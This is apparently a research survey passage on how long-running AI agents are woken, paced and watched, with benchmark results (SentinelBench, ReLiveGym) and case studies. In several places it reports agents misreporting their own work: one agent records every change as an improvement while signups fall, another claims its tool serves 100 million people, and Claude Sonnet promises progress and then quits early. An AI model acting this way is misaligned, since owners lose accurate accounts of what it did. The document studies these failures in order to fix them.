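*SentinelBench*, which Microsoft Research and the University of Florida published in June 2026, provides the best direct comparison of condition waits with repeated checking. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar, a job board and a stock-trading app. A script changes each website over ten minutes, and the event the agent is waiting for can occur at any time from ten seconds after the start.

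In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example by reporting when three more emails have landed in the junk folder. Another 42 also require it to act, for example by opening each new job listing and applying if it mentions a certain program. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

The agents used a web browser and saw the pages as screenshots. One version had a `sleep` tool, which pauses the agent for as many seconds as the agent chooses. The other had a `wait_for` tool, which takes a condition in plain words and a maximum waiting time.

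In the `sleep` version, the agent picks each delay, and it can also skip the delay or stop watching altogether. No outside program prompts it again. The results therefore compare waiting for a condition with a form of self-pacing, and they can't show how a harness that wakes the agent on a set schedule would have done.

#### How wait_for works

The tool watches the text of one web page.

1. It saves the page's text as a baseline.
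2. Every second, it reads the text again and compares it with the baseline. The comparison produces blocks, each of which is a continuous stretch of text that has changed.
3. It discards any blocks that the model has already judged.
4. If there are new blocks, it sends them to the model along with the condition, and the model answers whether they satisfy it. A "yes" ends the wait.
5. After the first "no", at least 20 seconds must pass before the tool calls the model again. After the second, the minimum is 40 seconds, and from then on it is 60.
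6. In case the page doesn't update by itself, the tool reloads it after three minutes, again six minutes later, and then every eight minutes.
7. When the maximum waiting time is up, the tool reloads the page once more and sends the model all the changed blocks, including those it had rejected. If nothing has changed, the tool doesn't call the model.

The tool always compares the page with the original baseline, not with the page as it was a second earlier. This helps with requests such as "tell me when three more emails arrive". If the emails appear next to each other, they form one block that grows with each arrival. When the third email arrives, the tool treats the block as new again, and the model sees all three emails at once.

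Each check takes little compute because the model reads only the condition and the changed text instead of the whole session. Rejected changes also don't fill up the agent's transcript. But a change that comes just after a "no" may wait up to a minute to be checked, so an email could go unnoticed for that long on a page where other things keep changing.

#### What happened with GPT-5.4

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the three models, even though it ran at a low reasoning setting. The researchers also tested it on a slower version in which tasks could last 40 minutes.

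| GPT-5.4 | `wait_for`, 10 minutes | `sleep`, 10 minutes | `wait_for`, 40 minutes | `sleep`, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 seconds | 42.3 seconds | 54.8 seconds | 38.9 seconds |

The reaction time runs from the event until the agent reports that it has finished, so it includes any work the task requires. It covers only the tasks that the agent passed. GPT-5.4 reacted a few seconds faster with `sleep`, but used far more resources to do so.

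The `sleep` agents were expensive because they often paused for only five to ten seconds, or not at all, before looking at the page again. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with `sleep` and 6 with `wait_for`. When the tasks became four times as long, the median cost rose about fourfold with `sleep` but only doubled with `wait_for`. The most expensive single task cost $31.15 with `sleep` and $10.59 with `wait_for`.

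Much of this tenfold difference in cost comes from poor pacing, and an agent that polls sensibly would do better. Claude Code's minimum delay of 60 seconds, for instance, would limit an agent to about 40 checks in 40 minutes. The difference shows how badly an agent can pace itself, and newer models with better guidance may come much closer to the cost of `wait_for`.

GPT-5.4's other problem with `sleep` was stopping too early. It sometimes checked the chats, found no message of the kind the user wanted and reported this as its final result, although the task was to keep watching. Most of the failures with `sleep` in the 40-minute version were early stops. A fixed clock would make this mistake less harmful, because the harness would wake the agent again. With `wait_for`, the agent was slightly more likely to miss the event and keep waiting until time ran out.

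The overall scores don't show that `wait_for` did worse than `sleep` on tasks that required action. In the ten-minute version, `wait_for` passed 35 of the 38 tasks that only required watching, while `sleep` passed 29. Of the 20 in which nothing happened, `wait_for` passed 19 and `sleep` passed 14. But of the 42 tasks that required action, `wait_for` passed 21 and `sleep` passed 25. The other two models also did worse on these tasks with `wait_for`. This is probably because the tool watches a single page, and many of these tasks depend on text that appears only after the agent opens a conversation or listing.

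#### The two weaker models

GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open one, succeeded about as often with either tool. GPT-4o passed 48% of tasks with `wait_for` and 46% with `sleep`, and Qwen passed 48% and 49%. These scores are inflated because about 20 of each model's successes came from the tasks in which nothing happens, which a stuck agent also passes.

Both models cost about half as much and reacted about twice as fast with `wait_for`. GPT-4o's median reaction time fell from 48.6 to 22.8 seconds, and Qwen's from 123.8 to 60.1.

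*SentinelBench* mostly tests conditions that stay true once they occur, like the arrival of an email. A share price that dips for five seconds and recovers would be much harder, because `wait_for` might detect the dip but have to delay calling the model until after the price had recovered. The benchmark's events also occur at random times, so an agent can't improve by learning when to expect them, as it could with a real build.

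### Using a small model as the trigger

A text comparison can detect that a page has changed but not whether the change matters, so `wait_for` needs a language model for the second step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied build progress, tested a much smaller model for a similar decision in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*

Some assistants follow what a person does on a computer and offer help without being asked. One of them calls a language model every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. Each call costs money, even if the assistant then stays silent.

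Liu and colleagues' system represents the person's activity as a graph. The nodes are events, such as an edit to a file, and the files, programs, websites and search queries those events involve. Links connect each event to the items it involves and to the events just before and after it, so two edits to the same file are connected through that file. A small neural network uses the graph to estimate the probability that the latest event warrants help. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system calls a language model to write a suggestion and gives it the recent history and up to 20 items that seem relevant.

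The network has 1.16 million trainable parameters and uses a fixed text encoder with another 109 million. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Two Qwen3 language models trained to make the same yes-or-no decision took 40 and 79 milliseconds on the server.

Pairing the network with 14 language models raised every model's F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many suggestions are right with how many opportunities the assistant catches. The average gain was 16.7 points. GPT-5.4 gained only 3.1 points, while the small Qwen3-8B gained 46.

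Better timing accounts for only a small part of this. When the researchers kept the list of relevant items but called the language model at every event, the average score fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the items with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points. The network seems to help more by selecting relevant items for the language model than by choosing when to call it.

The network's predictions of when to act are also fairly rough. Given one event that requires a suggestion and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model tested and 50% for guessing. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well a leading model would do.

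This is weak evidence about agents that run unattended. The data were recordings of people working at their computers, and another AI model judged the suggestions. If a desktop assistant misses a chance to help, the person can still ask for help. An agent that watches a server may wait weeks for one failure, with nobody there to notice if the agent misses it. It would also have few past failures to train a network on. The study does show that, given enough labeled examples, a program can decide with little compute whether to call a language model, but this level of accuracy is too low to rely on for detecting an outage.

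### When no event arrives

Many websites and older systems don't send events, so a program has to check them repeatedly. This takes much less computation than waking the agent, but somebody still has to choose an interval, and some sites limit how often a program may visit.

An agent sometimes has to act because something hasn't happened. For example, a customer hasn't replied for three days, or last night's backup never started. No source sends an event for this, so the agent needs a timer. The program that waits for the customer's reply could wake the agent if none arrives within three days.

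Another difficulty is that somebody has to write the condition in advance. A watcher that looks for error codes won't react if a website loads normally but shows every price as zero. A condition in plain words, as in `wait_for`, is more flexible, but the model still checks only whether the page meets that condition. An agent that wakes on a timer with a broad instruction to check the website might at least notice the prices. The longer an agent runs, the more likely something has changed that the original condition doesn't cover.

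The watcher can also stop unnoticed, because the agent can't tell a stopped watcher from one that has no events to report. According to Anthropic, Monitor watches don't restart when a user resumes a closed Claude Code session, although recurring jobs do. When Cloudflare unloads an agent from memory, the agent loses its open web requests and anything it was waiting to receive through them. A separate alarm for dead processes can catch some of these failures, but not a watcher that is running with the wrong condition.

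For these reasons, some designs combine events with a slow timer. Claude Code's self-paced loop can use Monitor to react to changes and keep a long delay as a fallback. Anthropic also lets users attach several triggers to one cloud task, so a task that reviews every new pull request can also run nightly. In OpenClaw's older heartbeat feature, the regular check could pick up background tasks that had finished.

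A backup timer can run less often than a timer used alone because it only has to catch the events the watcher misses. For the website that fails about once a week, checked in fresh sessions, the formula for the best fixed interval gave about 23½ minutes and a total cost of $3.36 a day for checks and delays. If a watcher catches nine out of ten failures immediately, the event rate in the formula falls to a tenth. The best interval then grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 75 minutes, and the total cost falls to about $1.06 a day.

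This calculation assumes the watcher keeps working. If it stops, only the timed checks can find failures, and with 75 minutes between checks, an outage goes unnoticed for 37 minutes on average instead of 12. The agent should therefore also use its regular wake-ups to check that the watcher is still running.

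## Keeping to the task over days and weeks

An agent that runs for a month has to do its job as well in the fourth week as in the first, after dozens or hundreds of wake-ups. *SentinelBench* doesn't test this, because its tasks end within 40 minutes. The best evidence comes from ReLiveGym, where Jin and colleagues ran agents through weeks of recorded news, market data and Reddit posts.

### Eight tasks and three triggers

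ReLiveGym replays the recordings in order, and its clock moves only while the agent waits. The agent can see only what had appeared by that point in the recording. All the data is from March 2026 or later, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so their training data can't include what happened.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | Warn of sharp price moves on eight prediction markets before they start | 4 weeks |
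| Forecasting | Keep current probabilities for 60 questions about world events | 31 days |
| Resolution | Recognize from the news when events have settled a question, with one claim per question | 45 days |
| Popularity | Recommend new Reddit posts that will get at least 50 comments in a day | 30 days |
| Daily digest | Send a list of ten popular posts from the day before | 30 days |
| Price check | Report the prices of three assets every hour | 14 days |
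| Web filing | Enter companies' financial filings in a web form before the stock exchange next opens | 2 months |
| Brokerage | Protect each new trade within two hours and answer demands for more collateral within four | 14 days |

Each agent had one of three triggers: a sleep tool for single delays, a watcher program that it wrote itself, or a schedule.

The third trigger in ReLiveGym, which Jin and colleagues call "cron", combines a fixed clock with a job list. They set a baseline schedule for each task, such as every six hours for breakout news and once a day for the digest, which the agent can read but not change. The agent can also add its own single or recurring wake-ups, each with a note about its purpose. We therefore can't tell from a good score which part helped. In the only week-long cron log they reproduce, the agent never added a wake-up, so the baseline schedule may account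 for most of any benefit.

The eight models, all fairly cheap, were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Jin and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol because even some of the cheaper ones used up $20 in a single run. We therefore can't infer much from the results about how Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do.

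### No trigger was best for every task

The table below gives the average scores of GPT-5.6 Terra, the more expensive of the two OpenAI models. The number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied between repeated runs. A perfect score is 100 on every task, but the scoring rules differ too much to compare scores across tasks.

| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
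| Breakout news | 10 ± 2 | 15 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 |
| Forecasting | 17 ± 8 | 34 ± 10 | −5 ± 10 |
| Resolution | 12 ± 3 | 17 ± 2 | 15 ± 7 |
| Popularity | 38 ± 14 | 65 ± 18 | 19 ± 7 |
| Daily digest | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Price check | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Web filing | 23 ± 14 | 71 ± 18 | 83 ± 6 |
| Brokerage | 71 ± 9 | 60 ± 16 | 64 ± 28 |

On web filing, the sleep tool did badly because agents sometimes skipped whole days. A filing counts only if it is in the form by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange, so an agent that sleeps for two days can't make up for what it missed. The baseline schedule prevents such gaps. Cron scored higher than sleep for six of the eight models on this task. It also cost more. Terra, for example, spent $14.96 per run with cron and $1.74 with the sleep tool. But spending and scores were only weakly related across all models and triggers,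 so the extra spending alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

Forecasting had the opposite result, where seven of the eight models did worse with cron than with sleep. Agents woke most often under cron, and they kept moving their forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Many of these confident forecasts were wrong.

The scoring rule penalizes this heavily. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An agent that goes from 90% to 99% sure lowers its penalty from 0.02 to almost zero if it is right, but raises it from 1.62 to 1.96 if it is wrong. The change lowers the average penalty only if the agent is wrong less than about once in 18 times.

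An agent would score zero on this task by answering 20% to every question, since the answer was yes for 20% of them. Terra's average under cron was slightly worse than that. The agent couldn't have known the 20% in advance, but the comparison shows how little a month of regular revisions achieved. The likely explanation is that a model asked to review its forecasts will often change them even when it has learned nothing new. Jin and colleagues didn't test this separately, for example by waking agents often but allowing revisions only after new evidence.

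They also report that cron beat sleep on the brokerage task across the eight models, but in their own average scores cron was ahead for four models and sleep for the other four. Cron helped some of the weaker agents, raising Haiku from 29 to 74 and DeepSeek from 40 to 85, while the best result was Qwen's 90 with the sleep tool.

Watcher programs worked best where the task needed no judgment. On the price check, a program can fetch the prices and send the report itself, so the model hardly has to run. Terra got a perfect score this way, and two weeks of hourly reports cost 23 cents. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored almost 100 with a watcher, 57 with the sleep tool and 37 with cron. Hermes, from Nous Research, similarly lets a user schedule a script and receive its output without calling a model.

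### Repeated runs of the same agent differ widely

For the five strongest models on each task, Jin and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the trigger, the combination of the two, and differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. Differences between repeated runs accounted for the most variation on every task. The trigger accounted for 31% on web filing but only 7% on forecasting. On popularity, the combination of model and trigger accounted for 38%, so a trigger that suits one model may be wrong for another.

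Some of the variation is luck, such as whether an agent issues a particular warning, and longer tests would reduce that part. But some of it comes from behavior that lasts for a whole run, such as sleeping too long each time or spending the entire budget early. In the popularity task under cron, for instance, Haiku ran out of money after an average of only 23% of the month.

For most tasks, cron made the results more consistent. The next table gives the typical standard deviation between repeated runs, again for the five strongest models.

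| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check | 27.5 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| Popularity | 11.8 | 16.0 | 6.1 |
| Web filing | 19.3 | 30.0 | 14.3 |
| Brokerage | 26.1 | 30.0 | 20.2 |
| Forecasting | 15.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |

Variation between runs matters because an owner normally runs an agent once, not five times. On the price check, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 68 with the sleep tool, with a standard deviation of 43. Under cron it averaged 99, with a standard deviation of less than one. An agent that picks a bad delay can keep picking it for weeks, and a baseline schedule that the agent can't change limits the damage.

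The large differences between runs also make small differences in the scores unreliable. Jin and colleagues ran each set-up only three to six times and don't rank individual pairs of model and trigger. Terra's results on web filing and forecasting are far enough apart to take seriously, but its brokerage results aren't.

### Drift and fixed habits

Some agents worked well at first and then stopped following their instructions. In one run of the daily digest with the sleep tool, Haiku delivered its lists normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing lists on the last day, although a day without a digest scores zero. The agent still had its instructions, because the harness always kept the original task when it dropped the oldest messages from a transcript that had passed 60,000 tokens.

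A fixed schedule doesn't prevent this kind of drift. In a run with cron, an agent woke on schedule but missed notifications because it had decided on its own to wait for more comments before notifying anyone.

The opposite problem was sticking to a bad habit. On the popularity task, agents with the sleep tool often chose an interval on the first day and kept it, and their median delay changed by less than an hour from week to week. One Qwen run woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

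The agent could have predicted this from its instructions. A recommendation earns full credit if the post is brand new, and the credit falls evenly to zero over six hours. If posts arrive at a steady rate, an agent that wakes every 12 hours can earn at most 25% of the credit on average. The limit is 50% with six-hour intervals and 92% with hourly ones. Waiting a little makes it easier to see which posts are becoming popular, but that can't justify 12-hour intervals. The agent could also have corrected its mistake within days by checking how popular its earlier picks had become.

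Cron agents also had fixed habits. One Qwen agent did nothing each time it was triggered. Its wake-ups all happened on schedule, so a log of them would have looked normal.

Agents occasionally planned well. One of the prediction markets was on whether the US central bank would go all of 2026 without cutting interest rates. At midnight on March 6, Terra noted that an employment report was due later that day and slept until 13:40. It then filed a warning that the price would fall, one minute before it fell sharply. In a run with the same tool, Luna woke at about midnight most days and missed two of the three sharp moves that week.

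Agents rarely planned ahead like this. In repeated runs of Luna and Terra, Jin and colleagues saw an agent plan for the employment report once with the sleep tool, three times with a watcher and never with cron. An agent on cron may have less reason to plan ahead because it wakes every six hours anyway, but there are too few cases to be sure.

### Correcting a bad habit

Jin and colleagues tested two ways for agents to learn from their results. In one, the harness ran three copies of the agent at once. Each day it accepted only the output of the copy with the best record so far, and it dropped weaker copies on the second and seventh days. On the popularity task, this raised the average score for both models, Luna and Qwen, with each of the three triggers. With the sleep tool, Luna rose from 43 to 49 and Qwen from 24 to 32. Running the three copies this way cost about 1.6 times as much as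 running a single agent.

Running copies of the agent works here because a bad interval shows up in the results within days. It didn't consistently help with breakout news, where agents failed for other reasons. It also needs a score during the job, which an agent waiting for a rare server failure won't have.

The other method gave the agent a daily summary of its past decisions and their results. This improved five of the six combinations on the popularity task, but Luna's score with the sleep tool fell from 43 to 37. Telling an agent about its results apparently doesn't always make it abandon a poor strategy.

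In a smaller experiment, a coding agent rewrote Luna's harness every three days during the breakout news task. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote it, the changes included a limit on how long Luna could sleep between checks, and the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.3. The three runs varied too much to be sure of the gain. When Luna rewrote its own harness, it added rigid rules, such as normally requiring a headline to contain at least one of 45 listed words, and the score fell to 7.3.

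A simpler remedy would be for the harness, every few days, to show the agent its recent delays and what it missed during them, and require it to choose its interval again. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Starting fresh every hour

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether agents do better when they start a new session at each wake-up, which ReLiveGym didn't test. The researchers put coding agents on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task beyond being curious. Thirteen of the agents used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and ran for 30 hours each. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness immediately prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

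Claude Code summarizes a conversation when it gets too long, a process called compaction. Cloos and colleagues found that even with compaction, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, in which they answered each prompt without doing anything. Starting a new session every hour helped.

The harness warned each agent five minutes before a reset so that it could update its notes. The next session started with all of the agent's general knowledge and a one-line summary of each past event. The agent could open longer descriptions of the events.

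Cloos and colleagues don't say how much the resets helped. Even with them, agents sometimes replied to several prompts in a row with a single dot, often after describing this as a rest. In the main experiment the island also returned to its original state every hour, which gave the agents their blocks back and may have encouraged them to start something new. An agent without a task also has no obvious reason to keep working. The finding is still a useful warning for anyone planning to run one session for days with immediate re-prompting. An agent that wakes twice a day would probably take much longer to reach the same state, because its transcript grows more slowly.

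### What carried-over notes preserve

Cloos and colleagues measured how much the agents' notes helped by comparing the 13 experienced agents with 13 agents that started new one-hour tasks with empty notes. The experienced agents, given the same kind of tasks, placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the others. Eight of the experienced agents and two of the others built more than two five-block towers.

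But the notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders, and its towers became significantly taller after the researchers erased every mention of the belief. All the agents had instructions in their notes file to mark uncertain claims and rewrite disproven ones, so good instructions for note-taking don't fully solve the problem.

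Notes can also carry a habit from one session to the next. At the start of each session, another agent looked at a list of the shapes it had already made, then built one that was missing. It drew a new figure in 25 consecutive sessions but never climbed onto a raised platform, because it had not recorded how. This was harmless on the island, but an agent with a real job could get stuck in the same way on whatever its notes cover.

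The AI Village, a public experiment by the charity AI Digest, has run agents on shared projects since April 2025. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agents work for four hours every weekday. A server prompts each agent again after every action during those hours, so the agents don't choose when to work. About every 40 actions, an agent writes down what to remember and starts a new session. The system prompt always includes the current goal.

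Agents still forget things. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. Earlier models also drifted from their goals for long periods. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, GPT-5 and o3 worked on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned goals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped.

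*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes a larger version with 27 agents and an eight-hour day. After a series of short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually added an automatic timed reminder for idle agents, which compensated for Sonnet's poor judgment about when to stop, though it took several reminders to get Sonnet working again.

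Kozobarich also found that repeated summaries keep an agent's conclusions but lose its doubts. In one project, agents offered charities a website for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents took this as evidence that their tool was useful and saved a note to mention it in all later messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million people. If the notes had included the original email, a later session could have noticed the mistake.

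### Agents left running overnight

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives another example of drift. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. In the second phase, it had a tool for setting itself reminders and a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and moved from business to "eternal transcendence".

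Each agent's message probably gave the other a reason to reply. If so, the two had created a loop with no gap and no stopping condition, even though no clock re-sent a prompt. Anthropic eventually stopped the late-night conversations with firmer prompts. A harness could also limit how many messages two agents exchange before a person or a new order has to start the next run.

One of the most useful changes in the shop was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. A checklist like this helps a long-running agent because the harness can supply it at every wake-up, regardless of what the agent has forgotten.

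A long transcript may have contributed to another failure, in The Wall Street Journal's version of the shop, where a reporter used forged board documents to persuade the agents to give everything away. According to the newspaper's report in To Vima, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs said that Claudius might have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. But the forged documents might also have fooled a fresh session.

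### Mistaking stagnation for progress

An agent can stay active and remember its goal but still make no progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied this with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, which went live if an evaluator accepted it and was undone if the evaluator rejected it.

A simulation calculated the number of signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent ran in a separate container with no network connection to the simulation, so it couldn't see this calculation. Park and Choi tested the separation before every run.

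They compared three evaluators. One accepted whatever the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier decisions, and was told to reject anything without good evidence. The third checked the simulated signups and accepted a change only if they had gone up. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, and the site started with about 33 signups.

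| Evaluator | Highest signups | Final signups | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 95 | 77 | 100% | 100% |
| A stronger model | 100 | 87 | 40% | 63% |
| The signup count | 113 | 113 | 0% | 100% |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes left signups unchanged or reduced them. In one run, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear button. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a named testimonial, which are all commonly recommended for such pages. Each addition reduced signups, which ended at 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

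The stronger model caught many of the bad changes but also rejected 38% of the good ones. It could detect that a change made the page longer, but it couldn't predict how visitors would respond. Park and Choi tested this explanation with a second task, in which the evaluator could verify success from the files, for example by counting the steps. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task. The agent's own report was still useless, since half of the changes the agent approved achieved nothing.

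The signup count's perfect percentages follow from its rule, so the useful finding is how often the other two evaluators were wrong. The size of the difference depends on the simulation, in which the researchers decided what visitors like. The study used only one agent model and six cycles per run. But Park and Choi point out that in experiments on real websites, many ideas that experts find convincing also make no difference or do harm.

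The study was prompted by a real case that lasted much longer, in which an agent ran a consumer website for six weeks. The agent judged each cycle of its work by whether it had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but writing about it counted as new analysis, so the loop continued. After the owners switched to an outside check of real results, the agent's next cycles moved from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case without a comparison, so the shift may have had other causes.

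The same weakness affects Claude Code's `/goal` command, whose evaluator sees only the conversation. For a goal like "get more customers", the agent would have to bring reliable outside figures into the conversation, and those figures would have to measure the right thing. In Park and Choi's simulation, the agent raised signups by removing the email confirmation step. This counted as an improvement on the signup metric, but the stronger model flagged the resulting increase in unverified accounts as a problem, which a real business might well care about.

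An outside measure could also help set how often an agent wakes. The agent doesn't need detailed feedback, since a version in which it saw only whether a change had passed ended at 110 signups, close to the 113 with full figures. A harness could therefore count rejected changes and, after several in a row, wait longer before the next wake-up or ask the owner for a new direction.

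## Noticing that an agent has stopped or stalled

An agent that works alone for weeks can stop without its owner noticing, because neither a sleeping agent nor a stopped one produces output.

### Four kinds of failure

A scheduled agent can fail in four ways.

1. The wake-up never fires, for example because the computer is off or the scheduler has a fault.
2. The run starts and dies. The process may crash, or the provider may reject the first model call. A run that stops halfway to wait for a permission nobody grants has much the same effect.
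3. The run finishes without useful work. An agent that can't reach the website it has to check may note this in its transcript and end normally.
4. The loop ends too early, or continues after the job is done.

How easily an owner can notice each failure depends on the schedule.

| Failure | Fixed clock | Self-pacing | Condition wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wake-up never fires | Exposed, because the next run has a known time | Hidden, unless something outside the agent stores the chosen time | Hidden, because there may have been no event |
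| The run starts and dies | The next run starts anyway and may find the damage | The loop may end, because the run never chose a next time | The event may disappear, unless an inbox keeps it |
| The run does nothing useful | Hidden, because runs keep arriving on time | Hidden, and the agent may even choose longer delays | Hidden until somebody misses the result |
| The loop ends too early | Exposed, because the next run doesn't arrive | Hidden, because it looks like a long delay | Hidden, because it looks like a quiet period |
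| The loop continues too long | Likely, but a row of empty wake-ups exposes it | Less likely, because the agent can end the loop | Hidden, because an unneeded watcher rarely wakes the agent |

Most incidents that large services report publicly are of the first kind. On March 8, 2026, Claude's desktop app froze for users with scheduled tasks in time zones where the clocks had just gone forward. According to Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026), the app looked for tasks in the skipped hour, couldn't resolve them and got stuck in an infinite loop. According to outages.live's *Trigger.dev* (2026), scheduled tasks stopped working on December 2 on Trigger.dev, a platform that runs background jobs for other companies' software.

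Evidence about the other kinds comes mainly from individual users. Aident's *Claude Code Scheduled Task Didn't Run?*, a vendor's guide, collects public bug reports from three days in July 2026. In some, the "last run" time advanced although no session had started. In others, Claude Code recorded interrupted tasks as successful. As Aident warns, such reports can't show how often this happens.

Some loops end early because of the product's own rules. Claude Code's loops, for example, expire after seven days, so one meant to watch something for two weeks stops halfway. Anthropic's cloud tasks skip their runs if the user's GitHub connection expires. They resume on their own if the user reconnects within 72 hours. After that they turn off, and the user has to switch them back on even after reconnecting.

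### How long to wait before raising an alarm

A *watchdog* is a separate process that raises an alarm or restarts the agent when an expected signal doesn't arrive. The signal can be as simple as a web request that the harness sends at the end of each run. The hard part is choosing how long the watchdog should wait.

With a fixed interval, the alarm can go off when one interval plus a margin has passed since the last signal. Suppose a job starts every hour, takes between 2 and 12 minutes, and signals when it finishes. The longest normal gap between signals is 60 + (12 − 2) = 70 minutes, when the shortest run is followed by the longest. If the last signal came at 9:02, the next is due by 10:12.

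Claude Code deliberately delays an hourly job by up to 30 minutes, but the delay is the same on every run, so the time between signals doesn't change. A watchdog that counts from the last signal can still use a 70-minute timeout. One that checks for a signal by a set time has to allow for the full 30 minutes, unless it is configured with the job's actual delay.

The margin also has to allow for delays from other work in the same session. Thinking Through Code, a programming blog, describes a user who asked Claude to check a deployment every five minutes, then kept asking other questions in the same session. Ten minutes after the deployment finished, the user had received no message and suspected that the scheduler had stopped. Claude Code sends scheduled prompts only between turns, so a busy session can delay them and make the scheduler appear broken. A loop that somebody relies on should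 have its own session.

An owner may also tolerate one missed run. Robust Perception's *Idempotent cron jobs are operable cron jobs* recommends basing alerts only on the time since the last success. For a daily job, it suggests an alarm after 26 hours, which is one day plus the longest likely run. For an hourly job that only needs to succeed every few hours, it suggests waiting until at least two runs have failed. In the example above, waiting for a second failure would move the alarm from 70 minutes to 130.

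Self-pacing changes the calculation because the delay varies and starts when the previous run ends. Suppose the agent finishes at 9:02 and chooses to sleep for 4½ minutes. The next run can take up to 12 minutes, so its signal is due by about 9:19. If the watchdog has access to the chosen delay, it can raise the alarm then. Otherwise, it has to allow for the longest delay Claude Code permits, an hour, and wait until 10:14.

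| Schedule | What the watchdog knows | Longest normal silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every hour | The interval | 70 minutes |
| Self-paced, agent chose 4½ minutes | The chosen delay | 16½ minutes |
| Self-paced, agent chose 4½ minutes | Only the one-hour maximum | 72 minutes |
| Self-paced, agent chose 4½ minutes | Only a 30-day maximum, as in Speakeasy | 30 days and 12 minutes |

With self-pacing, a watchdog can therefore raise the alarm sooner than with an hourly clock, but only if it receives the scheduled wake-up time. The harness should send this time, because it sets the timer and can change the agent's request. If Claude Code shortens an eight-hour request to one hour, a watchdog that relied on the request would wait seven hours too long. The harness also has to report unusual cases, such as the fallback wake-up that Claude Code schedules when Claude doesn't choose a time.

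Under self-pacing, silence can also mean that the agent ended the loop because the job was done. The watchdog can't distinguish this from a crash unless the harness sends a message when the agent finishes. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for such messages. An agent registers with a status server and states how often it will send a heartbeat (here a signal that it is still running, not a wake-up prompt). If the server receives nothing for 2.5 times the stated interval, it marks the agent as unreachable. An agent that shuts down properly sends a final message, and the server then stops expecting heartbeats.

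The proposal suits agents that run constantly better than agents that sleep. Its longest heartbeat interval is five minutes, and an agent whose process exists only during a run can't send anything between runs. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the hosting platform report on the agent's behalf. But those reports confirm only that the platform is running, and none of the five message types has a field for the agent's next promised wake-up time. As a result, the server could list an agent as idle for days after its timer had disappeared. Developers can add their own fields, and the promised wake-up time would be a good one.

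### Slow or dead?

A missed deadline doesn't prove that an agent has crashed. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), studied networks with no limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. In such a network, a watchdog can't be certain whether a silent process has crashed or is only "very slow", because a reply could still arrive after any timeout.

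Failure detectors are judged by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects a process that is still working. A shorter timeout finds crashes sooner but raises more false alarms.

Chandra and Toueg also describe a practical compromise. If a suspected process turns out to be alive, the detector withdraws the suspicion and waits longer for that process from then on. For the hourly job, a run of 40 minutes would set off a false alarm, and the watchdog would then allow for runs of that length. One unusually slow run could delay every later alarm by half an hour, so an owner may prefer to reset the limit after a while.

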